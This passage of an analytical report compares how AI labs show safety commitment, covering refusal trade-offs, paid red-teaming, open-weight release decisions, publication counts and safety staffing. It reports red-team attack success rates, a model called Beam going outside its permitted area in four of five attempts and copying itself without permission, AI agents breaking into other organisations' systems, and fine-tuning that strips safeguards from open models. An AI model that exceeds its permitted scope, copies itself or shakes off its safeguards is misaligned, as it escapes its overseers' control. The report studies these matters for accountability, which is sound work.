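| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.6 | 1.9 | 19.5 | 177.9 |
| Inkling | 22.0 | 4.1 | 26.1 | 224.1 |

Claude ranks last if all mistakes count equally, but first if a dangerous answer counts ten times as much as a needless refusal. It overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol once a dangerous answer counts about 3.2 times as much. A weight of ten is probably far too low for questions about biological weapons and too high for rude jokes. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the adversarial part, so readers can learn almost nothing about a model's judgement from its refusal rate alone.

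Reflection saw the same trade-off while training the model that taught Beam its safety behaviour. One stage of training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage, which merged that model's behaviour into Beam, reversed most or part of each change. A lab that wanted to report a higher refusal rate could have stopped after the first stage.

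Companies also choose which rivals to compare themselves with. In xAI's August card, Grok 4.6 complies with 7% of the harmful or borderline requests on HackerBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol complies with 36%. Some of those requests could come from people defending a system as well as attackers. OpenAI might intend its model to help with them, which would count against it in xAI's test.

The numbers are more useful for comparing one lab's models over time, as long as the lab keeps the test the same. For that reason, Grok 4.20's greater tendency to follow malicious operators is a real finding. The Grok 4.5 card has no such audit, so it doesn't show whether xAI had fixed the problem.

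### What outside testers add, and what weakens their evidence

Outside testers can bring skills that a young lab lacks and use questions that the model has never seen. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, keeps its challenges private, so Beam could not have memorised the answers. In Irregular's evaluation, Beam's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of individual tasks, but it completed none of the longer scenarios that resemble a whole attack. Irregular concluded that the version it tested did not materially change the threat.

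Reflection commissioned Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, to run a broader set of tests. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried each scenario up to 200 times. It succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios but in most of the others, which included hacking, propaganda and hidden instructions. In a separate exercise, Gray Swan gave Beam a security task that it could finish only by going outside the permitted area, and Beam did so in four of five attempts.

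Reflection published these unflattering results and named the testers. That is better evidence of commitment than its good scores are, because a lab that wanted only a reputation for safety would have had a strong reason to leave such results out.

Payment still weakens the evidence somewhat. A testing company that hopes for more work has a reason to be tactful, and the customer decides what to test and what to publish. Gray Swan also supplied some of the attacks that Reflection used to train Beam, so the model may resist Gray Swan's methods better than other testers' methods. The data companies Handshake and Mercor together spent 1,500 hours trying to make Beam misbehave, and they also supplied conversations for Reflection's main refusal test. There may be few companies with the necessary skills, which would make some overlap hard to avoid.

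Who controls publication of the test results probably matters more than who pays for the tests. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and five independent testers each have a 40% chance of missing it. If all five publish, the chance that the flaw goes unreported is about 1%. If the lab sees the results first and can choose which to publish, it has a 92% chance of having at least one report that misses the flaw. Real testers would not be independent, and there is no sign that any of these labs has selected reports this way, but a reader who sees only the lab's summary cannot rule it out.

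xAI's outside testing is harder to assess. It gave unnamed evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 so that they could test its refusals and look for deception and scheming. The card includes none of their findings, and the released model may have behaved differently from the one they saw. The Grok 4.5 card names no outside safety tester. For Grok 4.6, xAI improved the access by giving evaluators a version without restrictions, which is what they need to find out how capable a model is at hacking. But it reports only that they "corroborated" its own results, again without naming them.

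Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission or money, as Reflection did with Inkling. Rivals gain from finding faults, so they are biased in the opposite direction from a tester the developer pays. xAI offers Grok 4.5 and 4.6 only through its own and its partners' services, so competitors can test them only with xAI's safeguards in place.

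## Publishing model weights: release decisions as evidence

Reflection could test Inkling without asking permission because Thinking Machines had published the weights. For the same reason, Thinking Machines could not have withdrawn the model if Reflection had found something dangerous. A lab that publishes its weights can't rely on fixing mistakes after launch, as a lab with private weights sometimes can. It has to find the serious ones before release, so its release decisions are good evidence of how careful it is.

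### What changes when the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have recalled its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month, because people who had downloaded it would have kept their copies even if OpenAI deleted its own.

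A company that hosts its model can also watch for misuse, ban customers, and filter prompts and answers. People who run an open model themselves can switch the filters off. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further, usually briefly) to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open text models. They conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make removing safeguards laborious.

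The refusal rates that Thinking Machines and Reflection published describe what an ordinary user will encounter, but provide little evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the same weights.

### Does openness make AI safer?

In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection repeats its argument that outside researchers help make open models safer by inspecting them. As an example, Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers know refusal training is shallow only because they could study open weights directly. In some models, the training affects little beyond the first few words of an answer. Both companies also worry about leaving power over AI with a few labs.

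*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, accepts many of these benefits but objects that each developer now decides alone how to release its models, with no shared standard. It calls each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards improve substantially. It favors stricter conditions for more capable models and possibly limiting some weights to verified users. Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because people may discover that a model was too dangerous only after its release. Casper and colleagues note that altered open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

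A lab could allow inspection by giving its weights only to researchers, which weakens the inspection argument for publishing them. But the lab would then be choosing its own inspectors, and outsiders would have to trust its choice, as they do with xAI's unnamed evaluators. The argument about power does support publication, because a lab that only lends its weights keeps control of them. But this argument doesn't show that an open model is safe. It shows at most that control of AI by a few companies would be worse, and people who worry more about engineered viruses than about monopolies could reasonably disagree.

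### Thinking Machines' path to release

Thinking Machines published its essay on 31 July 2026, the day after it released a smaller model, Inkling-Small. In the essay, the company proposes to judge both a model and the world it would be released into. For instance, a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used it to fix them.

The company therefore wants to widen access in stages:

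- Defenders get early access through an interface that the company controls. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, so that trusted organisations could prepare.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings.
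- The public gets monitored access, which shows the company how people misuse the model while it can still cut them off.

The company may then publish the weights, but says this won't necessarily happen. At each step it intends to choose the most open option the evidence supports. A model it holds back could become safe enough to publish once defences improve. The company also recognises that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse them.

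The essay is much less specific about the evidence. Thinking Machines calls it "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and lists questions it leaves open, including what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should cause a pause, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The company deserves credit for acknowledging these gaps, but an outsider would need most of those answers to predict whether it would hold back a particular model. The essay therefore can't yet be used to test the company's conduct.

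As of early December 2026, Thinking Machines does not seem to have published the more detailed framework it promised. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), from 5 November, still cites the July essay as the company's approach. The company has kept a smaller promise from the essay, to fund outside safety research. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from 24 August, offered up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. Credits presumably cost the company less than cash and bring it users, but they do pay for work on open-weight safety.

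### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If safeguards are easy to remove, training a model without the dangerous material might offer more durable protection. Thinking Machines hopes this will work in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents. If a developer leaves those documents out of the training data, an attacker who removes the model's refusals should get less dangerous information from it.

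Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and a third that found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. One of the successful methods used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it threw out many harmless documents. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Thinking Machines concedes that a capable model might work out for itself what the filter removed.

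Reflection filtered sexual content, personal data and operational hacking material, such as malware code, out of Beam's training data. It says future models will use filters tailored to individual harms. Biology would be a good first choice, since Beam scored highest of 13 models on questions about dangerous pathogens.

### Tests with the refusals removed

Before publishing Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests. It ran these versions through its tests on hacking and CBRN weapons and found that they gave no more help than existing open models. This test is much more relevant for an open model than its refusal rate, because it comes closer to measuring what an attacker would have.

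The company published no scores from this test, so outsiders can't tell how close the result was. It describes training the models to comply with requests but does not mention training them to be better at dangerous tasks, which an attacker with the right data might also try. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI went further with gpt-oss in 2025, fine-tuning the model to carry out malicious tasks before deciding to release it.

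Reflection's safety report on Beam describes no test of this kind. The omission matters most for its small trial with novices, in which the Beam group scored lower than the Kimi K3 group. Reflection calls this slight evidence that Beam is safer. But in Reflection's refusal test, Beam refused 83% of harmful requests about biological weapons, while Kimi K3 refused only 63%. The Beam group may therefore have scored lower partly because of refusals that an attacker could train away.

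Reflection's tests of biological knowledge and skill are less open to this objection. Beam refused about 5% of the questions in an advanced biology test, and none of the tasks in a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening. So Reflection has fairly good evidence of what Beam knows, but weaker evidence of how much a version without refusals would help a novice.

### The marginal-risk argument

Thinking Machines and Reflection both justified their releases mainly by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. This comparison is sensible for a single decision, because if attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives everyone else of a useful tool.

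If each lab releases a model only when it adds little to the existing risk, the releases together can still add a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that open models create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that each lab releases a model only if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. The first release could raise the yearly chance to 1.1%, and the second could raise it to 1.21%.

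| Releases so far | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | None |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
| 16 | 4.6% | 0.4 points |
| 24 | 9.8% | 0.9 points |

After 24 releases, the risk is almost ten times as high. A single release that raised the risk this much would have broken the rule by a wide margin, but the rule allows the same increase spread over 24 releases, so it does not limit the total increase.

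Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison "a moving target", and the baseline can change quickly. Inkling 2 Small came out 14 weeks after Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on an index of general ability, up from 13 for the older model, and found that it would be the highest-scoring open model from outside China once its weights were public. The index doesn't measure danger, but the next lab to make the comparison may have a more capable baseline.

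Reflection's definition of a "Critical" hacking risk has the same weakness. A model gets that rating only if it contributes decisively to serious harm in a way that no released open model, and no frontier model without robust safeguards, could have.

The best reply is that a fixed limit may achieve nothing. Once one company has published a dangerous model, others that stay below the old limit give up useful products without making anyone safer. The total risk also may not rise as it does in the table, because defenders adapt by patching software and screening DNA orders. A model that would be dangerous today might therefore be fairly harmless in two years.

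Labs can defend publishing a model's weights if the model really adds no risk beyond the baseline set by models already public, but they cannot measure risk that precisely. When a lab underestimates the danger, it publishes a more dangerous model and raises the baseline for everyone. Overestimates don't cancel this out, because keeping a harmless model private leaves the baseline where it was. Small mistakes therefore keep raising the baseline, since nobody can recall the weights and an attacker only needs the most dangerous model available.

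A better rule would keep the comparison with existing models but add a limit that other companies' releases do not change, such as a maximum rise in total risk from its level on a fixed date. A lab would sometimes lose business by keeping to such a limit, as Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment suggests. Thinking Machines goes partway towards such a rule by saying that finding a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangers easier to exploit, for instance because the model is easy to customise and handles images and sound.

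### Licences and use policies

A lab can also attach legal conditions to its weights. Two standard software licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, let anyone use, alter and sell a model with very few conditions. Some labs write their own, stricter licences.

| Model | Weights published | Licence | Main limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 | None |
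| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Mistral's own | Commercial use needs a separate licence |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | A list of banned uses, including military ones |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | MIT | None |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | xAI's own | No training of other AI models |
| Inkling | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | A separate use policy |
| Beam | October 2026 (technical report dated November) | Apache 2.0 | A separate use policy |

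The restrictions from xAI and Mistral mostly protect their businesses. xAI did not want competitors to train on Grok 2.5, and Mistral wanted companies to pay for Mistral Large 2. DeepSeek's licence for V3 did include rules about harm, but DeepSeek dropped them when it chose the MIT licence for R1. Dropping them is only weak evidence of carelessness, since DeepSeek could hardly have enforced them on people running the model in private.

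Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads the company's weights. It bans help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and attempts to bypass safeguards. But copies soon spread beyond the company's control. A page titled *Inkling* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers a copy not affiliated with the company under Apache 2.0, and someone who downloads it may never see the policy.

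Even a clear ban is difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it. Use policies may influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but they will not stop someone already planning mass murder. They also take little effort to write, so outsiders can infer little from them about a lab's commitment.

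The testing behind a release is better evidence. When Mistral released Mistral 7B, it said the model had no moderation mechanisms, and xAI published Grok-1 as a raw model not yet trained for conversation. Both models were weak by today's standards, so this probably did little harm. But in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral still offered only a prompt filter, without further testing of dangerous capabilities. They also note that within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek released a model about as capable without presenting comparable tests. On this evidence, Thinking Machines and Reflection have been considerably more careful with their open releases than Mistral or DeepSeek had been by 2025.

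### What would count as a costly signal

The most convincing evidence of a lab's commitment to safety would be for it to finish a model, find it too dangerous to publish, and keep the weights private while competitors gained users. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and that her new company may not publish every model either. A long delay for safety tests would be weaker but still useful evidence. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing.

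Thinking Machines has come closest among the six labs. When Inkling came out, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company was holding back Inkling-Small's weights until testing was complete. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates Inkling-Small's release to 30 July, 15 days after Inkling's. In November, the company launched Inkling 2 Small with closed weights and said it intended to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was finished.

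These delays are consistent with the July essay, but they probably cost the company little money. It sells access to its models through Tinker, and customers can't get the models elsewhere while the weights are private. A lab that cared nothing about safety might also sell access before releasing the weights. Thinking Machines also named the week of release before the testers had finished, which suggests that it did not expect them to find much. Meanwhile, Tinker customers could fine-tune the model, although the company could monitor them and revoke their access. Keeping the weights private for months after testers found a problem would be much better evidence that the company cares about safety.

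By early December 2026, none of the six labs had publicly said it was keeping a finished model private because of safety test results. xAI keeps its newest models closed, but it has an obvious commercial reason to do so. Safe Superintelligence has published no weights, and outsiders don't know whether it has a finished model to withhold. Withholding a model over safety results would be especially hard for Reflection, which built its public case on openness and is already training a larger open model, so doing it would be unusually strong evidence of its commitment to safety.

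This absence should not count heavily against any of them, since they may not yet have built a model dangerous enough to withhold. But they can show that they are serious before they build one. Thinking Machines could publish the scores of its versions without refusals, along with the results that would make it stop a release. Reflection could run the same test on its next model before publishing the weights, and could filter dangerous biology out of the training data even if that made the model worse at ordinary biology questions.

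## Published alignment research and what counting it shows

Thinking Machines and Reflection defend open weights partly because open weights let outsiders do safety research. A lab can also do that research itself and publish it. Alignment research in the strict sense is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend, but most counts also include work against misuse, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A lab has to pay good researchers for years to produce much of this work, so a long list of publications ought to be a fairly costly signal. However, the number of publications a lab is credited with varies a lot depending on what is counted.

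### How the counts work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most useful count for this report because it covers three of the six labs. It counts technical research from 2023 to 31 May 2026 that is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". The count includes interpretability research and tests for dangerous capabilities, and can include published tools, code and data. It excludes model cards, work on capabilities and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

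| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For publications up to July 2025, the institute used a list that Zach Stein-Perlman created for his project AI Lab Watch. The institute then added later work and entries for five more companies, including xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman called an early version of the spreadsheet unreliable and his choices about what to include somewhat inconsistent. He had hoped to get researchers to score each paper for quality but gave up because he expected to struggle to find scorers, so a minor paper counts as much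 as a major one.

The change of compiler also makes recent trends hard to interpret. The table lists almost as many Google DeepMind publications for the first five months of 2026 as for all of 2025. That could be a real increase, or the institute may have searched more thoroughly than Stein-Perlman did.

Another problem is deciding which organisation to credit for a paper. Stein-Perlman mostly ignored collaborations between a lab and outside researchers, and called this "pretty bad". *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. Google DeepMind has 42 of these if each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, but 107 if one DeepMind author is enough.

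Under the looser rule, OpenAI has 74 publications and Anthropic has 51. This rule puts Anthropic last of the three, although it ranks first in the institute's count.

Where Anthropic publishes is probably part of the explanation. The conference count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, which its authors say make up a large part of safety work. It includes only nine papers on control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers, and five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. Labs do more work on both than the count includes.

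Counting blog posts causes other mistakes. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* covers 86 posts from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, published up to 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. Finke found a clear fall in the proportion of Anthropic's work that was about safety, but a reader pointed out that he had missed the company's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety posts appear. Finke accepted that he would need to redo the count.

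Older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* (2024) found papers by searching preprint titles for keywords and following links on company websites, but its authors later acknowledged that this had missed relevant papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which is undated, ranks Google first among all organisations, but puts Carnegie Mellon University ahead of Google when it counts only highly cited articles.

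Safety research has also become much more common in the conference data, rising from 0.7% of accepted papers in 2021, the year Anthropic published its first safety papers, to 8.3% in 2026. A lab therefore deserves less credit for publishing some safety research today, and it is more unusual for a lab to publish none.

### Thinking Machines: training methods first, safety later

Thinking Machines promised at its launch to help alignment research outside the company, but its first four research posts, from September and October 2025, were about other subjects.

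*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on reproducibility, explained why a model can answer the same prompt differently even on settings meant to remove all randomness. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. The post also showed how to prevent this.

The other three were on training methods. *Modular Manifolds* was about keeping a network's weights within set limits so that training stays stable. *LoRA Without Regret* was about when LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, works as well as full fine-tuning. *On-Policy Distillation* described training a small model by having a larger one grade the small model's answers token by token.

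Probably none of the four would count as safety research under the institute's rule, although safety researchers could use all of them. Being able to repeat an experiment exactly is useful to anyone studying a model's behaviour. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used a form of on-policy distillation in Beam's safety training. But the same methods help people build more capable models more cheaply, and that was their main purpose.

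Thinking Machines' July 2026 essay on open weights is easier to classify as safety work. It includes the study in which the company trained versions of its models not to refuse, but omits the scores. The essay's evidence on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models comes from other groups. It names the four organisations that tested Inkling before release (Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research), which the model card did not. The essay might still count as either zero or one safety publication, depending on how strict the criteria are.

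Thinking Machines seems to have a better reputation than this record supports. Finke wrote that people he knew thought it dedicated as much to making AI go well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. They may have been judging the founders' earlier work.

### The safety grants of August 2026

Thinking Machines' grants could produce more safety research than the company has published itself. Its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) gives researchers a year to use their Tinker credits, worth up to $50,000. The company claims no ownership of the results, and researchers who publish must use an open licence.

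That is generous compared with other labs' credits. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic usually gives outside safety researchers $1,000 in credits and that OpenAI gives up to $1,000. But both also help mentor researchers, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to an independent alignment fund. Google DeepMind's fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The terms of the Tinker grants don't specify how many will be awarded, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

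One concerning clause requires researchers to get the company's written approval before they publish anything that refers to the company or uses its materials, which include parts of its services. This would probably cover almost any project done on Tinker. If a grantee found that Inkling was easy to adapt for weapons work, the company could stop them from publishing that.

This may be ordinary legal caution, and there is no sign that Thinking Machines has refused anyone. Researchers without a grant can download Inkling and publish what they like. But a company that wants credit for supporting independent research should probably limit its veto to real security risks, such as instructions that would help an attacker.

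### Iris and Reflection's promised tools

Reflection's main contribution to public research on AI safety may be Iris Safety Evaluations, the tests used to produce Beam's refusal scores. In the November 2026 Beam report, Reflection said it would release safety research and open-source tools "in the coming weeks", starting with Iris. It is unclear whether it had released any of these by early December.

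For each of 15 kinds of harm, Iris has 60 conversations with a single request and 40 with several turns. People labelled each request on a four-step scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. A second part covers 11 of the 15 harms and tests whether a model using software tools will take a dangerous action, including when a simulated user repeatedly presses it to do so. Reflection can also run Iris with web search, or with instructions to the model to ignore its safety training.

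A language model grades the answers. To check it, Reflection had three people independently label 600 answers, and the model agreed with their majority view 91.5% of the time. It was good to run this check and publish it, but the grader and the people still disagreed on about one answer in 12, so a gap of a point or two between models doesn't mean much.

If Reflection releases the conversations and the grader, outsiders could check Beam's 88.9%. Other labs could also run their models on the same questions, which would make refusal rates much easier to compare. But public test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic gives this as one reason for building Petri, an open-source tool that generates new test conversations automatically. Reflection could get most of the benefit by publishing part of Iris and keeping the rest private.

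The Beam report also includes research findings that other labs could use. In one experiment, Reflection enlarged the model that taught Beam its safety behaviour from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the training data. Needless refusals fell by almost half on an early version of Iris, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The larger teacher model was apparently better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar, though somewhat less cautious.

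The institute's index did not cover Reflection. Even if it had, the institute might not have counted the Beam report, which is partly a model card and mostly about capabilities. Leaving it out seems too harsh, because a reader can learn more about safety training from it than from many short papers that would count.

Reflection plans to do more. Its advert for a safety researcher lists work on safeguards that survive fine-tuning and says the results should be public. Making such safeguards is perhaps the most important open problem for a company that publishes its weights. Reflection has also launched Laser, which uses AI agents to look for security holes. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* reported in November 2026 that only vetted security teams can use it. Restricting access is sensible, but Laser doesn't fulfil the promise of open tools.

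### xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

The institute found no qualifying research from xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek up to 31 May 2026. It also found none of them offering safety grants or mentoring to outside researchers.

xAI's zero is the most surprising, because Musk gave a safety argument for founding the company and it has had far more money than most new labs. The closest thing to alignment research that it has published is probably the audit in the Grok 4.20 card, which the institute's rule excludes.

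DeepSeek and Mistral do at least publish weights that other researchers can study. DeepSeek has also released copies of its models from partway through training, which let researchers see how a behaviour develops. DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, includes safety tests, but its subject is how to train a model to reason. Mistral would have at least one publication under the loosest counting rule, because someone from the company was one of many people who wrote a paper on openness and safety that came out of a November 2024 meeting.

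The institute may have missed something, as the 2024 survey did even for Google DeepMind. But all three labs were about three years old by the end of May 2026, and Anthropic published its first papers when it was 11 months old. The index did not cover Safe Superintelligence, which would also have scored zero.

### Adjusting for size

A lab with 60 people can't publish as much as one with thousands. Stein-Perlman thought that smaller labs should get more credit for the same amount of research, but found lab size too hard to measure. The example below shows what such an adjustment could do. It uses invented staff figures for the three large labs, and assumes that Reflection gets credit for one publication and that all its staff are researchers.

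| Lab | Publications | Research staff (assumed) | Publications per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1,500 | 3.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2,500 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 1,200 | 2.3 |
| Reflection | 1 (assumed) | 60 | 1.7 |

Google DeepMind drops from second place to last. It would fall behind OpenAI if it had more than about 1.4 times as many researchers. Reflection, which has a single publication, moves ahead of Google DeepMind, and a second publication would put it first.

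Reflection's score depends almost entirely on the date of the headcount. FutureSearch's *Reflection AI forecast* gives the company roughly 60 people in autumn 2025 and around 230 a year later. Using 230 instead of 60 lowers the score from 1.7 to 0.4. Per-head figures are too unstable to rank labs that have published only one or two pieces of research and are growing this fast. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek score zero at any headcount because they have no publications to count.

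### Objections to counting

A lab can have good reasons to keep safety research private. Explaining in detail how its filters catch questions about weapons, for example, would help people get around them. This is a fair reason to withhold research on filters and security, but a much weaker one for research on interpretability or ways of supervising models, which is less useful to attackers. A lab can also publish a result and leave out the dangerous details. Outsiders can't give credit for research they have no evidence of, since a lab that had done none could give the same reason for its silence.

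Commercial secrecy distorts the counts in the other direction. A commenter on Finke's post argued that the big labs rarely publish work that improves their best models, so safety looks like a larger share of their research than it is. Suppose a lab has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of each. Half of its papers would be about safety, even though only a tenth of its projects are. The number of safety papers is therefore a better guide to its safety work than their share, though neither shows how much the lab spends on making models more powerful.

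Some safety research also makes models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more obedient and easier to sell, and xAI blamed better instruction-following for Grok 4.20's greater willingness to help malicious operators. The Center for AI Safety states in *Research Projects* that it doesn't pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities.

Applying that rule to every lab would probably exclude too much. Alignment training accounts for 457 of the 2,328 papers in the conference count, and at least some of it makes models safer as well as more useful. But a lab would do much of that work for commercial reasons anyway, so it is weak evidence of commitment. Research with no obvious commercial use, such as interpretability in Anthropic's early years, is better evidence.

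A publication count measures one kind of investment. It can't replace evidence about conduct, because a lab can publish excellent research and still deploy its models carelessly. Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top of the institute's count, and AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The institute's reviewers gave each company a D+ for existential safety, the part of the index that includes this research.

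But published research can be useful to others even if the lab behind it behaves badly. Reflection used Anthropic's tool Petri for the audits in which it found Beam copying itself without permission.

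## Safety staff: job adverts, teams and departures

A lab's safety research and testing depend on people with rare skills, who can leave at any time. Outsiders don't know how many people work on safety at any of the six labs, so they have to estimate the number from job adverts, the names on papers, professional profiles, departures and what former employees tell reporters.

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

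A job advert is evidence that a lab wanted to hire someone, but not that it did. It costs almost nothing to post, and job sites may leave it up long after the lab has filled or abandoned the role. Author lists are better evidence that people did the work, but they leave out staff whose work is confidential and include people who have since left. People write their own professional profiles, so someone who spent a month on refusal training may describe it as AI safety.

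News coverage makes safety teams seem to shrink more than they do, because it reports when a well-known researcher quits but usually not when new people join. Former employees know the most, but unhappy ones are probably more likely to talk to reporters. Many former employees also have a reason to stay quiet, because they own shares in the company or want to keep working in the industry.

### Reflection's safety lead

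Reflection was advertising for a safety lead by 13 January 2026, nine months before it released Beam. The job was to look for weaknesses in the company's models by attacking them, and to act as "a critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases". Reflection wanted someone willing to make "high-stakes decisions" about releases who also had a "bias toward action". Start-up adverts often ask for a bias toward action, but most people would look for other qualities first in a gatekeeper.

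It is unclear whether Reflection filled the post. The advert was still on a job site in late November 2026, after Beam's release. Reflection had probably not just forgotten to remove it, because the advert's description of the company's mission had changed since January, from building "open superintelligence" to making intelligence "open and accessible". But Reflection may have updated that description in all its adverts at once. It might still have been looking for its first safety lead, or it might have hired one and been looking for another.

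By early December, Reflection was also advertising a much broader safety post. The duties include training Beam to behave safely, testing it for dangerous capabilities, running trials with people, writing the safety policies, checking each model against the risk thresholds before release, and helping to write the public report. If one small team does all of this, the people who trained the model will also judge whether the training worked. Outside testers reduce that problem, and Reflection wants the new hire to work with them and with government AI safety institutes.

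The adverts are weak evidence of commitment, but better than most because they are specific. Reflection, for instance, asks for filters cheap enough that other companies will run them alongside its open models, a requirement that someone writing an advert for show would be unlikely to think of.

### Thinking Machines after its departures

Thinking Machines' founders had more safety experience than those of most new labs. Lilian Weng had led work on safety systems at OpenAI. John Schulman had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate on alignment, and left Anthropic about six months later. Their careers are a good reason to expect competent safety work, but they don't show how much staff time the company devotes to it.

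The company lost several founders early on. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. All three were known mainly for building and training models, so their departures probably did little direct harm to safety work. The company still tested versions of Inkling that did not refuse requests before releasing the model that July, and it started its safety grants in August. Some staff were evidently working on safety, but it is unclear who led the work or whether the team had grown or shrunk.

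The Information reported that Thinking Machines and Meta had hired people leaving xAI in 2026. It is unclear whether any of those people had worked on safety.

### xAI: adverts, departures and anonymous accounts

Much more is known about xAI's safety staff, mostly because so many have left. After xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, staff at rival labs criticised the company by name. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" but said he appreciated its scientists and engineers.

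xAI advertised for safety staff soon afterwards. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* (2025) went up on 25 July, with pay of $180,000 to $440,000 a year. In another advert, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)*, the company sought people to measure and reduce Grok's tendencies towards deception, flattery and seeking power. But it had been recruiting for safety before the criticism. A job site removed an older advert, xAI's *AI Engineer & Researcher*, on 22 July, so the new ones may have partly replaced it. xAI later stopped taking applications for the alignment job, and it is unclear whether it hired anyone.

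*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, February 2026) reported that xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025. That figure comes from two unnamed people. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

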